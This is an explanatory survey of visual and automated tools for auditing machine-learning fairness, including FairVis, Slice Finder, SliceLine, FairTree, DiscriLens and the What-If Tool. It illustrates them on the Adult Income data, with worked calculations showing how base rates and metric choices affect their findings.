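FairVis offers ten measures for its strips, but four of them are simply 1 minus another measure. The false negative rate, for instance, is 1 minus recall, so a subgroup at the high end of one strip is at the low end of the other. An analyst who treats these as separate signs of trouble counts one problem twice. The ten measures don't include the selection rate, so the strips don't show demographic parity unless the analyst adds it as a custom measure.

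### What the strips showed for women and men

Cabrera and colleagues tried FairVis on the Adult data with a two-layer neural network that was 85% accurate overall. The strips showed that accuracy was almost 10 percentage points higher for women than for men, but precision and recall were higher for men. PAIR also found higher accuracy for women with a linear model, as did Wexler and colleagues when they compared a neural network and a linear model on 500 people.

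FairVis's network was more accurate for women than for men, although PAIR's walkthrough had suggested that predictions for under-represented groups, including women, were more likely to be inaccurate. High earners are rarer among women, so a model that always predicts a low income is already right for 89% of women and 70% of men. The network's overall accuracy of 85% and the gap of almost 10 points between the groups imply that it was right for roughly 92% of women and 82% of men, an improvement of about 3 points for women and 12 for men. FairVis shows each subgroup's true labels in a separate bar chart so that an analyst can check for this effect.

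Base rates also explain much of the difference in precision. When high earners are rare, even a low false positive rate produces many false positives relative to true positives. This is why the invented model in the first section had a precision of 45% for women and 73% for men, even though its error rates were the same for both groups.

Recall, by contrast, is calculated only over the high earners, so it does not depend arithmetically on how many there are. The base rate can still affect it through the model. In the D-BIAS sample, the odds against being a high earner are 88 to 12 (7.3 to one) for a woman and 69 to 31 (2.2 to one) for a man. If a model's scores are well calibrated and it can infer a person's sex, the evidence from a woman's other attributes must be about 3.3 times as strong as it would for a man before her score reaches 0.5. If such evidence is distributed similarly among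 high earners of both sexes, the model will miss a larger share of the women, a disadvantage that the accuracy strip alone would not show.

These comparisons depend on which outcome counts as positive. Cabrera and colleagues describe a model that predicts incomes *under* $50,000, for a loan forgiveness scheme, but their results fit the usual convention of treating high income as positive. If low income were the positive outcome, the invented model's precision would be 94% for women and 83% for men, reversing the order. An analyst should check the definition before deciding for which sex the model performs worse.

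### The four-fold display

D-BIAS compares two groups on a yes-or-no outcome with a four-fold display, which is made up of four quarter circles around a common centre. The left and right halves represent the two groups, the top and bottom halves represent the two outcomes, and the area of each quarter circle represents a frequency. Ghai and Mueller preferred this display to a confusion matrix shaded by brightness, which resembles the What-If Tool's display, because they considered sizes easier to judge than shades.

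Left-right symmetry in the display means equal outcomes across groups only if the chart adjusts for group size. With raw counts, the men's side of the Adult chart would be larger even if women and men had the same rate of high income. If that rate were 25%, the chart would show 224 high-earning women and 526 high-earning men.

Friendly (1995) solved this in *A Fourfold Display for 2 by 2 by k Tables* by rescaling the four numbers so that the two groups have equal totals and so do the two outcomes. The rescaling preserves the odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. For the D-BIAS sample, the odds ratio is (0.31 / 0.69) / (0.12 / 0.88), or about 3.3. When the odds ratio is 1, all four quarter circles are the same size.

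The table compares the quarter circles for high-earning women and men under three kinds of scaling.

| Scaling | Areas, women : men | Ratio of radii | Left-right symmetry means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 107 : 653 | 2.5 | Equal numbers of people |
| Equal group totals | 12 : 31 | 1.6 | Equal rates |
| Equal totals for groups and outcomes | 36 : 64 | 1.3 | Equal rates |

The chart understates differences for anyone who compares radii, as Friendly acknowledges, because a radius grows with the square root of the area. With his scaling, a group whose rate is 2.6 times as high has a quarter circle with a radius only 1.3 times as long. Symmetry is therefore easier to interpret than the size of an asymmetry, but D-BIAS users can consult the percentages.

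Full rescaling also hides how large the groups are and how common the outcome is. Friendly shows this with 1973 graduate admissions at Berkeley, drawing one chart for each of six departments. The rescaled charts don't show that few women applied to two of the departments with high admission rates. He had to draw a second set, in which the totals for women and men could differ, to show this.

His version includes confidence rings, arcs on either side of each quarter circle's edge that show the uncertainty in the odds ratio. If the rings of neighbouring quarter circles overlap, the data are consistent with equal odds. For the D-BIAS sample, his formula gives a 99% interval for the odds ratio of about 2.5 to 4.4, so the rings would not overlap.

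The D-BIAS display shows the labels in the data, so symmetry in it would not be evidence about a model's predictions.

### Sorted errors in RISE

The charts of error rates above count a prediction as simply right or wrong, so a narrow miss looks the same as a confident mistake. Chen and Grant (2026), in *RISE*, use a sorted curve to preserve the size and direction of each error. For every person, they calculate a signed residual:

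d = predicted probability of a positive outcome − true label

The residual d is the model's score minus the label, which is 1 or 0, so d lies between −1 and 1. In the Adult data, a high earner with a score of 0.7 has a residual of −0.3, and a low earner with the same score has a residual of +0.7. RISE sorts the residuals from lowest to highest and plots them against their rank. The high earners whom the model underestimated most are at the left end of the curve, and the low earners whom it overestimated most are at the right end. A flat curve near zero means that the errors are small, and a separation between the groups' curves suggests a disparity.

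RISE also draws a line at each group's median residual and summarises the comparison as 1 − |m₀ − m₁| / 2, where m₀ and m₁ are the two medians. A value of 1 means the medians are equal. Chen and Grant demonstrated the tool on image data, including driving scenes and handwritten digits, not on census data. Simple calculations suggest that the median would need careful interpretation on the Adult table.

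If a model gave everyone a score of 0, 88% of women and 69% of men in the D-BIAS sample would have a residual of 0, and the rest would have −1. Both medians would be 0, so the summary would be a perfect 1 even though the model misses every high earner. The curves would at least show a longer stretch at −1 for men. If a model instead gave every woman a score of 0.12 and every man 0.31, the scores would be calibrated within each sex, but the median residuals would be 0.12 and 0.31, so the summary would fall to 0.905. A difference between medians can therefore come from base rates alone.

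RISE marks two more points on each curve, called knees, where it bends between the flat middle and the steep ends. Two further indicators measure how far apart the groups' knees are horizontally and vertically, relative to the position of the knees on the overall curve. Chen and Grant tested three training methods on the driving scenes, with these results:

| | IGA | IRM | MBDG |
|---|---|---|---|
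| Accuracy | 98.3% | 48.9% | 96.0% |
| Median agreement (1 is best) | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.933 |
| Horizontal knee gap (0 is best) | 0.395 | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Vertical knee gap (0 is best) | 1.449 | 0.001 | 0.040 |

IRM has almost identical errors in both groups, but it is wrong about half the time, as the curve shows by lying far from zero. The other two results are harder to reconcile with the charts. Chen and Grant judge from the curves that IGA comes closest to the ideal and that MBDG has serious disparities, yet both knee indicators are much worse for IGA. Dividing by the position of the overall knee may be the cause. When a model is very accurate, that knee can be close to zero, so a tiny difference between groups becomes a large ratio. For example, if the overall knees were at −0.01 and 0.01, a gap of 0.01 between the groups at each knee would give a vertical indicator of 1.

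## Finding the subgroups a model serves worst

An analyst can compare dozens of subgroups in a strip plot but has to choose which ones to include, and checking one attribute at a time is not enough. Cabrera and colleagues illustrate this with an invented dataset of coloured shapes. Their classifier's accuracy is between 66.6% and 72.2% for every group defined by a single attribute, but only 40% for one combination of attributes. An intersectional bias is a disparity that appears for a combination of attributes and may not appear for each attribute alone.

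Averages can hide a model's poor accuracy on a subgroup. Suppose a model is right for 50% of young women and older men, and for 90% of older women and young men, with equal numbers in all four groups. Its accuracy is then 70% for women, for men, for the young and for the old, so a chart of accuracy by sex or by age alone would show no difference.

Checking every combination by hand is impractical. Sex, race, marital status and relationship have 2, 5, 7 and 6 values in the Adult Income data, and a subgroup can leave any of them unspecified. The number of candidate subgroups is therefore

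(2 + 1) × (5 + 1) × (7 + 1) × (6 + 1) − 1 = 1,007

The final subtraction removes the case with no conditions, which is the whole table. Adding the other four categorical columns (education, occupation, workclass and native country) raises the number of subgroups to about 97 million. Most of these are empty. Each person belongs to only 255 of them, so 48,842 people can fill at most 12.5 million.

Researchers have therefore automated the search. Their methods differ in how they form subgroups and what they compare each subgroup with, and both choices strongly affect the results on the Adult data.

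### Clusters of similar people in FairVis

FairVis first groups people who resemble each other and only then checks how well the model performs on each group. A script does the grouping before the analyst loads the data:

1. It replaces each categorical column with a set of columns containing 0 or 1, one for each possible value.
2. An algorithm called k-means places K centres among the records and assigns every person to the nearest one.
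3. The algorithm moves each centre to the average of its members, reassigns everyone, and repeats this until the groups settle.

The analyst chooses K, the number of clusters. A larger K gives smaller, more uniform clusters. Cabrera and colleagues also tried algorithms that find dense regions of any shape, but found k-means more useful because analysts could adjust K.

A cluster has no definition such as "married women". It is just a list of people who are similar overall, so FairVis has to describe it afterwards. It does this by calculating the entropy of each column within the cluster, which measures how evenly the members are spread over the column's values. For cluster k and column i,

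S(k, i) = − Σ (N_kv / N_k) × log(N_kv / N_k)

where N_k is the number of people in the cluster, N_kv is the number with value v, and the sum runs over the column's values. If everyone has the same value, the entropy is 0. With natural logarithms, a cluster that is 99% female has an entropy of 0.06 for sex, and one that is half female has 0.69. FairVis lists the columns with the lowest entropy first, along with the most common value in each.

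This description shows what the members have in common, which may not distinguish them from other people. If almost everyone in the table has the same value in a column, that column will have low entropy in most clusters. The analyst has to compare the cluster's histograms with the whole table's to notice this.

After finding a troubling cluster, the analyst can ask for similar ones. FairVis measures the distance between clusters k and k′ by comparing them column by column:

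D(k, k′) = Σ JS(G_k,f ‖ G_k′,f)

Here the sum runs over the columns f, and G_k,f is the distribution of values in column f within cluster k. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions P and Q are:

JS(P ‖ Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no values in common. For sex, the divergence between an all-female cluster and a half-female one is about 0.31. If two similar clusters have very different accuracy, the columns in which they differ may help explain why. If both have poor accuracy, the problem may affect a broader group that contains them.

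The divergence is less useful for subgroups the analyst defines by exact values, because it then only counts how many of those values differ. For these subgroups, FairVis changes one or two of the defining values and looks for the most surprising change in performance.

Clustering can find groups an analyst would not have thought to check. On the COMPAS records, one suggested cluster contained 249 people, mostly white women charged with felonies. Its false positive rate was 39%, compared with about 29% overall.

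### The wives and the 44 married daughters

Cabrera and colleagues present their Adult case through an imagined data scientist whose only prior suspicion is the gap between women and men. Her model is the neural network from the strip plots, which is 85% accurate overall. She sorts the suggested clusters by accuracy and finds that the model is only about 71% accurate on the lowest one. Most people in that cluster are women who are married to a civilian and whose relationship is recorded as "wife".

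She then divides all the women by marital status and relationship and looks for subgroups similar to this cluster. Among these, the model is least accurate for women who have a civilian spouse but are listed as "own child", presumably married daughters living with their parents. There are only 44 of them, and fewer than 20% have the positive label. She suspects that the small size and the skewed base rate caused the low accuracy, and plans to collect more data and try a more expressive model.

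The skewed base rate is not a convincing explanation, because it should make high accuracy easier to reach. Predicting low income for all 44 women would be right more than 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues don't state the subgroup's accuracy in their text, but if it was below 80%, the network did worse than that constant prediction. The network may have learned to associate marriage with high income and applied this to daughters who mostly had low incomes. The subgroup's false positive rate would test that idea.

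The 71% accuracy for wives should also be compared with the accuracy of giving the same answer for every wife. PAIR's chart of the Adult data showed that married people have the most even mix of high and low predictions. If about half of the wives are high earners, a constant answer would be right for only half of them, and the network would improve on it by about 20 points, compared with only about 3 points for women as a whole. The network would then have learned more about wives than about other women, even though it is still wrong about 29% of wives.

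### Adding one condition at a time

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, a tool that searches for subgroups, or slices, each defined by a list of conditions such as "education = doctorate and sex = male". The search uses the model's log loss, which penalises confident wrong scores most heavily. A perfect model has a log loss of 0, and one that gives everyone a score of 0.5 has 0.69.

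For each slice, the tool compares the average loss with that of everyone outside it. Dividing the difference by the typical spread of individual losses gives the effect size:

effect size = √2 × (loss inside − loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The main version of the search then proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates the effect size of every slice with a single condition.
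2. It takes the slices above a chosen threshold, starting with the largest, and tests whether the higher loss could be due to chance. A running budget limits false alarms.
3. It reports the slices that pass and does not divide them any further.
4. It adds one more condition to each of the other slices and repeats the process until it has found the requested number.

The search can handle the invented example with 70% accuracy everywhere because it still combines attributes that look harmless separately. The tool's alternative search, a decision tree, could miss that pattern because it divides people by one attribute at a time, and here neither attribute would improve the first division.

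With a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on about 30,000 Adult records, the main search returned these five slices first:

| Slice | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Married to a civilian spouse | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain of exactly $3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Capital gain of exactly $4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |

The first three slices are largely the same people, since husbands and wives together number 13,869. The random forest also did worse on husbands than on everyone else, so the cluster of wives that FairVis suggested may not reflect a bias against married women in particular. This result may not hold for the neural network, which is a different model, so an analyst should check how it does on husbands before drawing any conclusion about sex.

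The decision tree also began with married people. Its next four slices came from the remaining people and had at least four conditions each. One contained only seven people and another only five. Chung and colleagues skipped the significance test in this experiment.

### High loss and unfair treatment

Chung and colleagues suggest that their tool can reveal unfairness without the analyst naming any sensitive attributes in advance. Their random forest has a log loss of 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, and they treat the resulting effect size of 0.28 as a sign of discriminatory behaviour.

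Base rates can account for most of that difference, as they can for the accuracy gap in FairVis's strips. A model that used only sex and gave each woman a score of 0.11 and each man 0.30, roughly their base rates in the table, would have a log loss of 0.35 for women and 0.61 for men. The random forest's log loss is about 37% lower than that for women and 33% lower for men, so it learned a similar amount about both.

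They also argue that a difference in accuracy implies a difference in true or false positive rates, and therefore a violation of equalized odds. This is incorrect when base rates differ. The invented model in the first section had the same true and false positive rates for women and men, but its accuracy was 86% for women and 81% for men.

The opposite mistake, missing a group the model serves badly, is more serious for a fairness audit. Slice Finder's search reports only slices with higher loss, so it would not report women as a group, whose effect size is −0.29. Yet FairVis's strips showed that a network can be more accurate for women than for men and still find a smaller share of the high earners among them. Slice Finder accepts other scoring functions, and an analyst concerned about missed high earners could run the search on high earners alone. FairVis is more direct because the analyst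 can sort its clusters by recall.

The rule against dividing a reported slice has a similar drawback. Once the tool has reported married people, it will not examine black married people, however badly the model performs for them. In *SliceLine*, Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) criticise the rule because it might hide the slices with the largest errors.

### An exact search and its preference for large groups

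SliceLine removes that rule and gives every slice a score:

score = α × (slice error / average error − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1)

The slice error is the average error within the slice, n is the number of records, and α sets how much error counts relative to size. The search returns the highest-scoring slices that have positive scores and contain at least 32 people or 1% of the records, whichever is larger.

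Unlike Slice Finder, SliceLine is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices. It does not need to examine every combination of conditions, because adding a condition can never increase a slice's size or its total error. The algorithm uses these two limits to calculate the highest score that any subdivision of a slice could reach. If that score is too low to rank among the top slices, it skips all of that slice's subdivisions.

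The guarantee's usefulness depends on the score. With α at 0.5, a slice must have an error more than n / size times the average to qualify, so a slice with a tenth of the records needs more than ten times the average error. If a model is 85% accurate, the average error is 15%. Even a slice on which the model is always wrong has only 6.7 times that error, so no slice with less than 15% of the records can qualify.

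Wives make up roughly 5% of the records in Slice Finder's data. If a group of that size had FairVis's error of 29%, against 15% overall, then by the same arithmetic SliceLine would report it only if the analyst set α above about 0.95. An analyst looking for badly served minorities would need to know this, because they could otherwise take an empty list to mean that there are none.

### Drawing the slices and their overlaps

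Slice Finder displays its results in a scatterplot of slice size against effect size, linked to a table. The display does not show that the "husband" and "married" slices contain mostly the same people. *VISUAL AUDITOR*, by Munechika, Wang and colleagues (2022), runs Slice Finder's search and draws the results in two ways.

The Force Layout draws each slice as a circle and places it near others defined by similar columns. By default, larger circles represent more people, and darker circles represent slices whose log loss is further above the model's overall loss. The Graph Layout adds lines between slices that share many people, with thicker lines for larger overlaps, and pulls connected circles together. On the Adult data, this should draw husbands and married people close together with a thick line between them, so the analyst can treat them as one finding. The analyst can hide weaker connections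 with a slider.

The analyst can also hide small slices, keep only those that involve chosen columns, or switch to the slices where the model does unusually well. Munechika and colleagues limit slices to two columns to keep them easy to interpret, which excludes any combination of three, such as black women in a particular occupation.

### Testing for a shift along a column

Slice Finder's main search and SliceLine both need categories, so they divide a column such as age into ranges. If a model performs poorly for people under 25, a range from 20 to 29 mixes affected and unaffected people. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids this by adapting a method from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests. Researchers in that field check, for example, whether a test question is harder for women than for men of equal ability. They can also check whether a question's difficulty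 changes along a continuous attribute, such as age, without dividing it into ranges first.

FairTree's preferred version, the fluctuation test, starts from each person's residual, the model's prediction minus the true value. To test age, it sorts people from youngest to oldest and keeps a running total of how far their residuals are from the average:

W(t) = [1 / (σ√n)] × Σ (R₍ᵢ₎ − R̄), summed over the first nt people

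R₍ᵢ₎ is the residual of the i-th person in order of age, R̄ is the average residual, σ is the standard deviation, and t runs from 0 to 1. If the errors are unrelated to age, positive and negative terms largely cancel and the total stays close to zero. If the model overestimates young people, the total climbs until the age at which the overestimation stops, then falls back to zero. The result is significant at the 5% level if the total's maximum distance from zero exceeds 1.358, and the age at which that maximum occurs shows where to divide the group.

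Suppose a table has 400 people, of whom 100 are under 25. Relative to the truth, the model scores those 100 people 0.15 higher than everyone else, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.35. At age 25, the total should reach √400 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.15 / 0.35, or about 1.6, which is enough to detect the shift.

A second test does the same with squared residuals. The first test detects statistical bias, meaning predictions that are consistently too high or too low for some people. The second detects a change in variance, meaning predictions that are more erratic for some people. Debelak suggests that bias might call for changing how the model is trained, while high variance often means there is too little good data about a group.

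FairTree covers several columns by building a tree of subgroups. It tests each column, divides the people at the most significant point, and repeats the process within both parts. For a column with many unordered categories, it uses half the data to order the categories by average residual and the other half to run the test. Like Slice Finder's decision tree, it tests one column at a time, so it could miss a pattern whose effects cancel out within each column.

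### FairTree's simulations

Debelak simulated essay grades and shifted the predicted grade for half of the essays. Each dataset had five columns, and only one was related to the shift. He compared the fluctuation test with two settings of SliceLine and with a permutation test, which shuffles group membership thousands of times to see what differences arise by chance. The table shows the share of 500-essay datasets in which each method reported any column.

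| Size of shift | Fluctuation test | Permutation test | SliceLine, α = 0.6 | SliceLine, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 3% | 4% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 7% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 9% | 0% | 34% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 88% | 0% | 96% |

SliceLine's zeros follow from its scoring formula. With α at 0.6, a slice with half the records needs more than 1.67 times the average error to get a positive score. Even the largest shift gave the affected half only about 1.2 times the average squared error, so SliceLine was very unlikely to find it at this setting. Its score is better suited to finding large groups with much higher error than to detecting a modest shift.

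Other simulations tested harder cases:

- When the affected group made up 20% of 500 essays, the fluctuation test detected the problem in 91% of datasets. At 10%, this fell to 32%.
- When the shift affected only boys writing on one topic, the fluctuation test found it every time, and SliceLine found it about half the time.
- When the shift began at a certain age, the fluctuation test again found it every time. SliceLine, which received age in four ranges, correctly identified it in 2% of datasets.
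- When the model penalised one topic and girls and boys tended to choose different topics, the fluctuation test's rate of correct detection fell to 66%, because it could also blame gender.

The last result matters most for an audit of the Adult data, where sex is closely linked to relationship, occupation and working hours. A significant result for one of these columns doesn't show which of them is responsible.

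The fluctuation test also distinguished between types of error reasonably well. It correctly classified 89% of the datasets with only bias, 83% of those with only a change in variance, and 80% of those with both.

### FairTree on the Adult data

To test on real records, Debelak trained a random forest on the Adult data, with 85.5% accuracy, and then distorted its predictions for about 9,000 people held out from training. He added 0.35 to the score of everyone under 25 and random noise to the scores of people who worked more than 55 hours a week. He tested four columns: age, weekly hours, years of education, and a shuffled copy of age that should show no effect.

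Both versions of FairTree reported age, hours and education, and neither reported the shuffled column. The permutation test correctly labelled the change for age as bias and the change for hours as variance. The fluctuation test labelled both changes as a mixture of bias and variance. Debelak's explanation is that the large sample made minor differences significant. The fluctuation test took 21.6 milliseconds, compared with 26.4 seconds for the permutation test.

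Debelak then divided age and hours into ranges of ten. FairTree now placed the change in age at 35, ten years too late. SliceLine missed both planted faults and reported men instead. This is similar to Slice Finder's result, and base rates may be part of the reason here too. FairTree might also have reported sex, but Debelak left sex and race out of the four columns.

Base rates also affect the variance test when the label is yes-or-no. Suppose a model again gave every woman a score of 0.12 and every man 0.31, matching the base rates in the D-BIAS sample. The bias test would find no difference between the sexes. But the variance of the residuals would be 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.11, for women and 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21, for men. The variance test would flag this difference at any sample size typical of the Adult data, although the model uses the same information about both groups. The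 difference arises because men's incomes are more evenly split between the two labels, so more data about men would not remove it.

### Comparing women and men within a subgroup

The searches so far compare a subgroup with other people, who may differ from it in many ways. DiscriLens, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning*, present, asks instead where a model treats women and men differently although they are otherwise similar. For a subgroup s, it calculates the risk difference:

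RD = P(Ŷ = 1 | women, s) − P(Ŷ = 1 | men, s)

This is the demographic parity difference within the subgroup. The result depends on which people count as similar. In an invented example of college admissions, 42% of women and 50% of men receive places, but the gap disappears among applicants with the same subject and test score. Wang and colleagues call attributes that justify a difference in this way resolving attributes. The tool finds subgroups in three steps:

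1. An algorithm looks for attributes that appear to influence the outcome directly. It proposes these as resolving attributes, after removing the protected attribute and any proxies that the analyst has identified. The analyst can change the list.
2. A second algorithm collects rules that describe the model's predictions, such as "women in federal jobs who work more than 65 hours a week receive a low prediction", with the share of cases in which each rule holds.
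3. The tool pairs rules that are identical except for sex. If the shares differ by more than a chosen threshold, and the rule includes all the resolving attributes and no proxies, it reports the subgroup.

In the Adult example, the model is a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between high and low earners. In the subgroup of federal employees with an education level below 8 who work more than 65 hours a week, it predicts a low income for all of the women but only 80% of the men.

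DiscriLens displays such subgroups in three linked charts. A scatterplot shows each subgroup's size and risk difference. A matrix has a row for every subgroup and a column for every attribute, with shaded blocks for the values that define each subgroup. The third chart, the RippleSet, shows how subgroups overlap. If two subgroups share members, it draws separate circles for people in the first only, in the second only and in both. Each person is a dot or a square in a circle, filled in if the prediction is favourable. The colour shows which sex is at a disadvantage and by how much. An ordinary diagram of overlapping shapes becomes hard to read with more than three sets, but Wang and colleagues have not tested the RippleSet with more than seven.

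Whether the tool finds anything can depend on which attributes the analyst treats as resolving. A professor who tried it on student records found no discriminatory subgroups in the training data. When he stopped treating absences and the responsible parent as resolving attributes, it found several. He pointed out that two analysts could reach opposite conclusions. The tool also handles only one protected attribute at a time, so it cannot search for bias that depends on sex and race together.

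*Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) also compares two populations within the same subgroup. Its method, DiffSub, starts with soft boundaries on each column and adjusts them gradually, so it needs no ranges chosen in advance. It favours subgroups that contain many people from both populations and show a large difference between them, and it penalises those in which other attributes still affect the outcome. In one illustration, people aged 45 to 70 with a certain level of education have roughly the same incomes as the whole population, but women's and men's incomes differ considerably within that subgroup. A search that compared the subgroup only with everyone else would overlook it.

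DiffSub can also compare two models on the same people. On the Adult data, Xu and Vreeken used it to find subgroups where a logistic regression and a gradient boosted model had different error rates. In one subgroup, people without doctorates who had capital gains between $2,609 and $95,725, the regression was wrong 20% of the time and the boosted model 3%. Two-thirds of this subgroup were high earners. Slice Finder had also identified capital gains, but only as two isolated amounts with fewer than 100 people each.

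### What the developers tested

The methods have different blind spots, and their developers tested different things.

| Method | What it can miss | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| FairVis | Subgroups whose members fall into different clusters | Two example analyses, without participants |
| Slice Finder | Parts of a slice it has already reported | Finding subgroups with randomly changed labels |
| SliceLine | Small subgroups | Whether an exact search is feasible on real datasets |
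| Visual Auditor | Combinations of three or more columns | Opinions of four practitioners |
| FairTree | Patterns that cancel within each column | Finding planted errors in simulated and Adult data |
| DiscriLens | Combinations of protected attributes | Tasks completed by 16 students |
| DiffSub | Further subgroups, since each run returns one | Finding planted subgroups in simulated data |

Chung and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about clustering. They chose subgroups at random, changed labels within them with a probability of 50%, and measured how many of the affected people each search found. Slice Finder's main search did best on simulated data, followed by its decision tree, with k-means far behind. On the Adult data, the average effect size of the k-means clusters was around zero, so grouping similar people did not reliably produce high-error groups. FairVis also uses k-means,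 but it lets the analyst sort the clusters by performance, which may bring the few bad ones to the top. Cabrera and colleagues left for future work a test of whether FairVis's suggestions match the groups that users consider important.

Planted errors let researchers score a search exactly, but they are simpler than a real model's errors. Randomly changed labels affect everyone in a subgroup alike and are unrelated to base rates, which influence many of the results on the unaltered Adult data.

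The two studies with participants tested the displays more than the searches. In Munechika and colleagues' study, four data scientists and engineers each spent an hour using Visual Auditor on either the Adult data or German loan records. They rated it 6.75 on a seven-point scale for helping them understand a model's bias and 5.50 for ease of use. They worked at Fiddler AI, which helped develop the tool, and the researchers did not check whether the participants' conclusions were correct.

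Wang and colleagues asked 16 engineering students questions with right answers, such as which person would face the most discrimination. The students used DiscriLens for one dataset and a conventional overlap diagram with a searchable table for the other. Adult was the simpler of the two datasets. The students were faster with DiscriLens and significantly more accurate in every comparison but one. Both conditions already displayed the subgroups, so the study shows that the students could read the charts, but not whether DiscriLens had found the right subgroups.

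## Editing a record and moving the decision threshold

Charts and subgroup searches compare the predictions a model has already made. To find out what it would predict for someone slightly different, an analyst has to change a record and run the model again. The What-If Tool was built for this. It treats the model as a black box, using only the records it sends in and the scores that come back. It therefore works on a neural network, a random forest or a system whose owner keeps its workings secret.

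Wexler and colleagues demonstrate record editing and threshold adjustment with two models that predict whether each of 500 people from the Adult test file has a high income. One is a multilayer neural network and the other is a linear classifier. The tool's opening chart plots one model's score against the other's, so people on whom the models agree lie near the diagonal. The demonstration follows one person far from the diagonal, who has a capital gain of $3,411. The linear classifier predicts a high income for this person, while the network predicts a low one.

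### Changing a value and rerunning the model

The analyst selects the person's dot, types a new value into the record and reruns both models. Changing the capital gain from $3,411 to $20,000 raises the network's score from 0.336 to 0.991, above the default threshold of 0.5. The linear classifier predicts a high income before and after the edit.

This shows that a large capital gain is enough to change the network's prediction for this person, but not that the original gain was too small. The next operation gives a reason to doubt that interpretation, though it is the natural one.

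### The nearest record with the opposite prediction

Instead of inventing a record, the tool can search the loaded data for the most similar person who received the other prediction. Wexler and colleagues call this person a counterfactual, and warn that the word has a different meaning in causal analysis. The search needs a measure of distance between two people, which the tool builds up column by column:

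Numeric column: distance = |a − b| / σ

Categorical column: distance = 0 if the values match, otherwise Σ pᵥ²

Here a and b are the two people's values, σ is the column's standard deviation, and pᵥ is the share of records with value v. The sum Σ pᵥ² is the probability that two randomly chosen records have the same value. By default, the tool adds the column distances. It can also take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives more weight to one large difference than to several small ones.

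The network's nearest counterfactual for the person in the demonstration was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had a capital gain of zero. So the network predicted a high income for a similar person with less capital gain, even though raising the first person's gain had also produced a high prediction.

The distance formula affects which neighbour the search returns. With the Adult table's shares of men and women, a difference in sex counts as 0.6685² + 0.3315², or about 0.56. If the fourteen occupations were equally common, a difference in occupation would count as only 0.07. The search will therefore tend to return someone of the same sex in a different job, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that occupation matters more to the model. Capital gains have a similar problem, because a few values near $100,000 inflate the standard deviation. If that deviation were $7,000, the step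 from $3,411 to zero would count as 0.49, less than a difference in sex. A later version of the tool let analysts supply their own distance function, according to the release notes of TensorBoard, the Google dashboard that included the tool.

The nearest counterfactual is at least a real record, so its combination of values is possible. But it usually differs from the selected person in several columns, so the comparison can't separate their effects. *Towards Responsible AI* (Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues, 2022) says that users of the tool can compare a person with a counterfactual and "infer a reason to an outcome". In the Adult example, though, the reason could have been the hours, the age, the capital gain or some combination.

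### Varying one attribute across its range

The analyst can isolate the effect of capital gains by holding the rest of the record fixed and plotting the model's score for a series of capital gains values. For a numeric column, the tool uses ten evenly spaced points between the lowest and highest values in the data. For a categorical column, it draws a bar for each of the most common values.

The linear classifier's score rose steadily with capital gains. The network's score was high at zero, lower for small gains and high again for large ones, which explains both earlier results. The network had learned to treat a small gain, but not a zero gain, as a sign of low income. To judge whether it is right to do so, the analyst would have to look at the actual labels of people with small gains.

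The default points could easily miss such a dip. If the loaded records run from zero to $99,999, the ten points are about $11,100 apart, so none falls between zero and $11,100. The analyst can set a narrower range, but would first have to suspect that something is there.

Wexler and colleagues call these charts partial dependence plots. Statisticians usually reserve that name for the average curve over all records, which the tool can also draw. The curve for one record is an individual conditional expectation plot, a term from *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013). That paper proposed such plots because averages can hide opposite effects. If longer hours raised the score by 0.2 for half the people and lowered it by 0.2 for the other half, the average curve would be flat, and an analyst might conclude that the model ignored hours.

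Both kinds of plot can include people who are very unlikely to exist. For example, the age plot for a 50-year-old with a doctorate includes a score for a 17-year-old with a doctorate. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that changing one attribute alone produces unrealistic records whenever the attributes depend on each other, and advises checking for such dependence first. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) suggests drawing a curve as a solid line only where the values are plausible for that person. This requires estimating which values are plausible given the other columns, which the What-If Tool doesn't do.

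### Changing sex and leaving everything else

Changing a person's sex to see whether the prediction changes seems to be the edit most relevant to fairness, but on the Adult data this test can go wrong in two ways.

Changing a husband's sex to "Female" while leaving relationship as "husband" creates a record that, given the table's categories, should occur only as a coding error. The training data contains almost no such records, so the score depends on how the model happens to extrapolate. A large change in the score is therefore poor evidence of how the model treats real women.

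If editing only the sex column leaves a prediction unchanged, that doesn't show that the model is unbiased, because proxies for sex remain in the record. For example, a model might ignore the sex column but add 0.3 to the score of anyone listed as "husband" and 0.1 to the score of anyone listed as "wife". Changing only a husband's sex would have no effect, but also changing "husband" to "wife" would lower the score by 0.2. Even that edit leaves occupation and working hours unchanged, and deciding whether to change them too requires assumptions about cause and effect.

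The extreme case is a model trained without the sex column, for which the edit can never change anything. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, setting, tested such models on the Adult data and two other datasets. Their method has three parts:

1. A decision model predicts income without using the sensitive attributes.
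2. For each person with a negative prediction, a generator makes small changes to the record until the prediction becomes positive.
3. A separate classifier, trained to guess sex from the same columns, examines the changed record.

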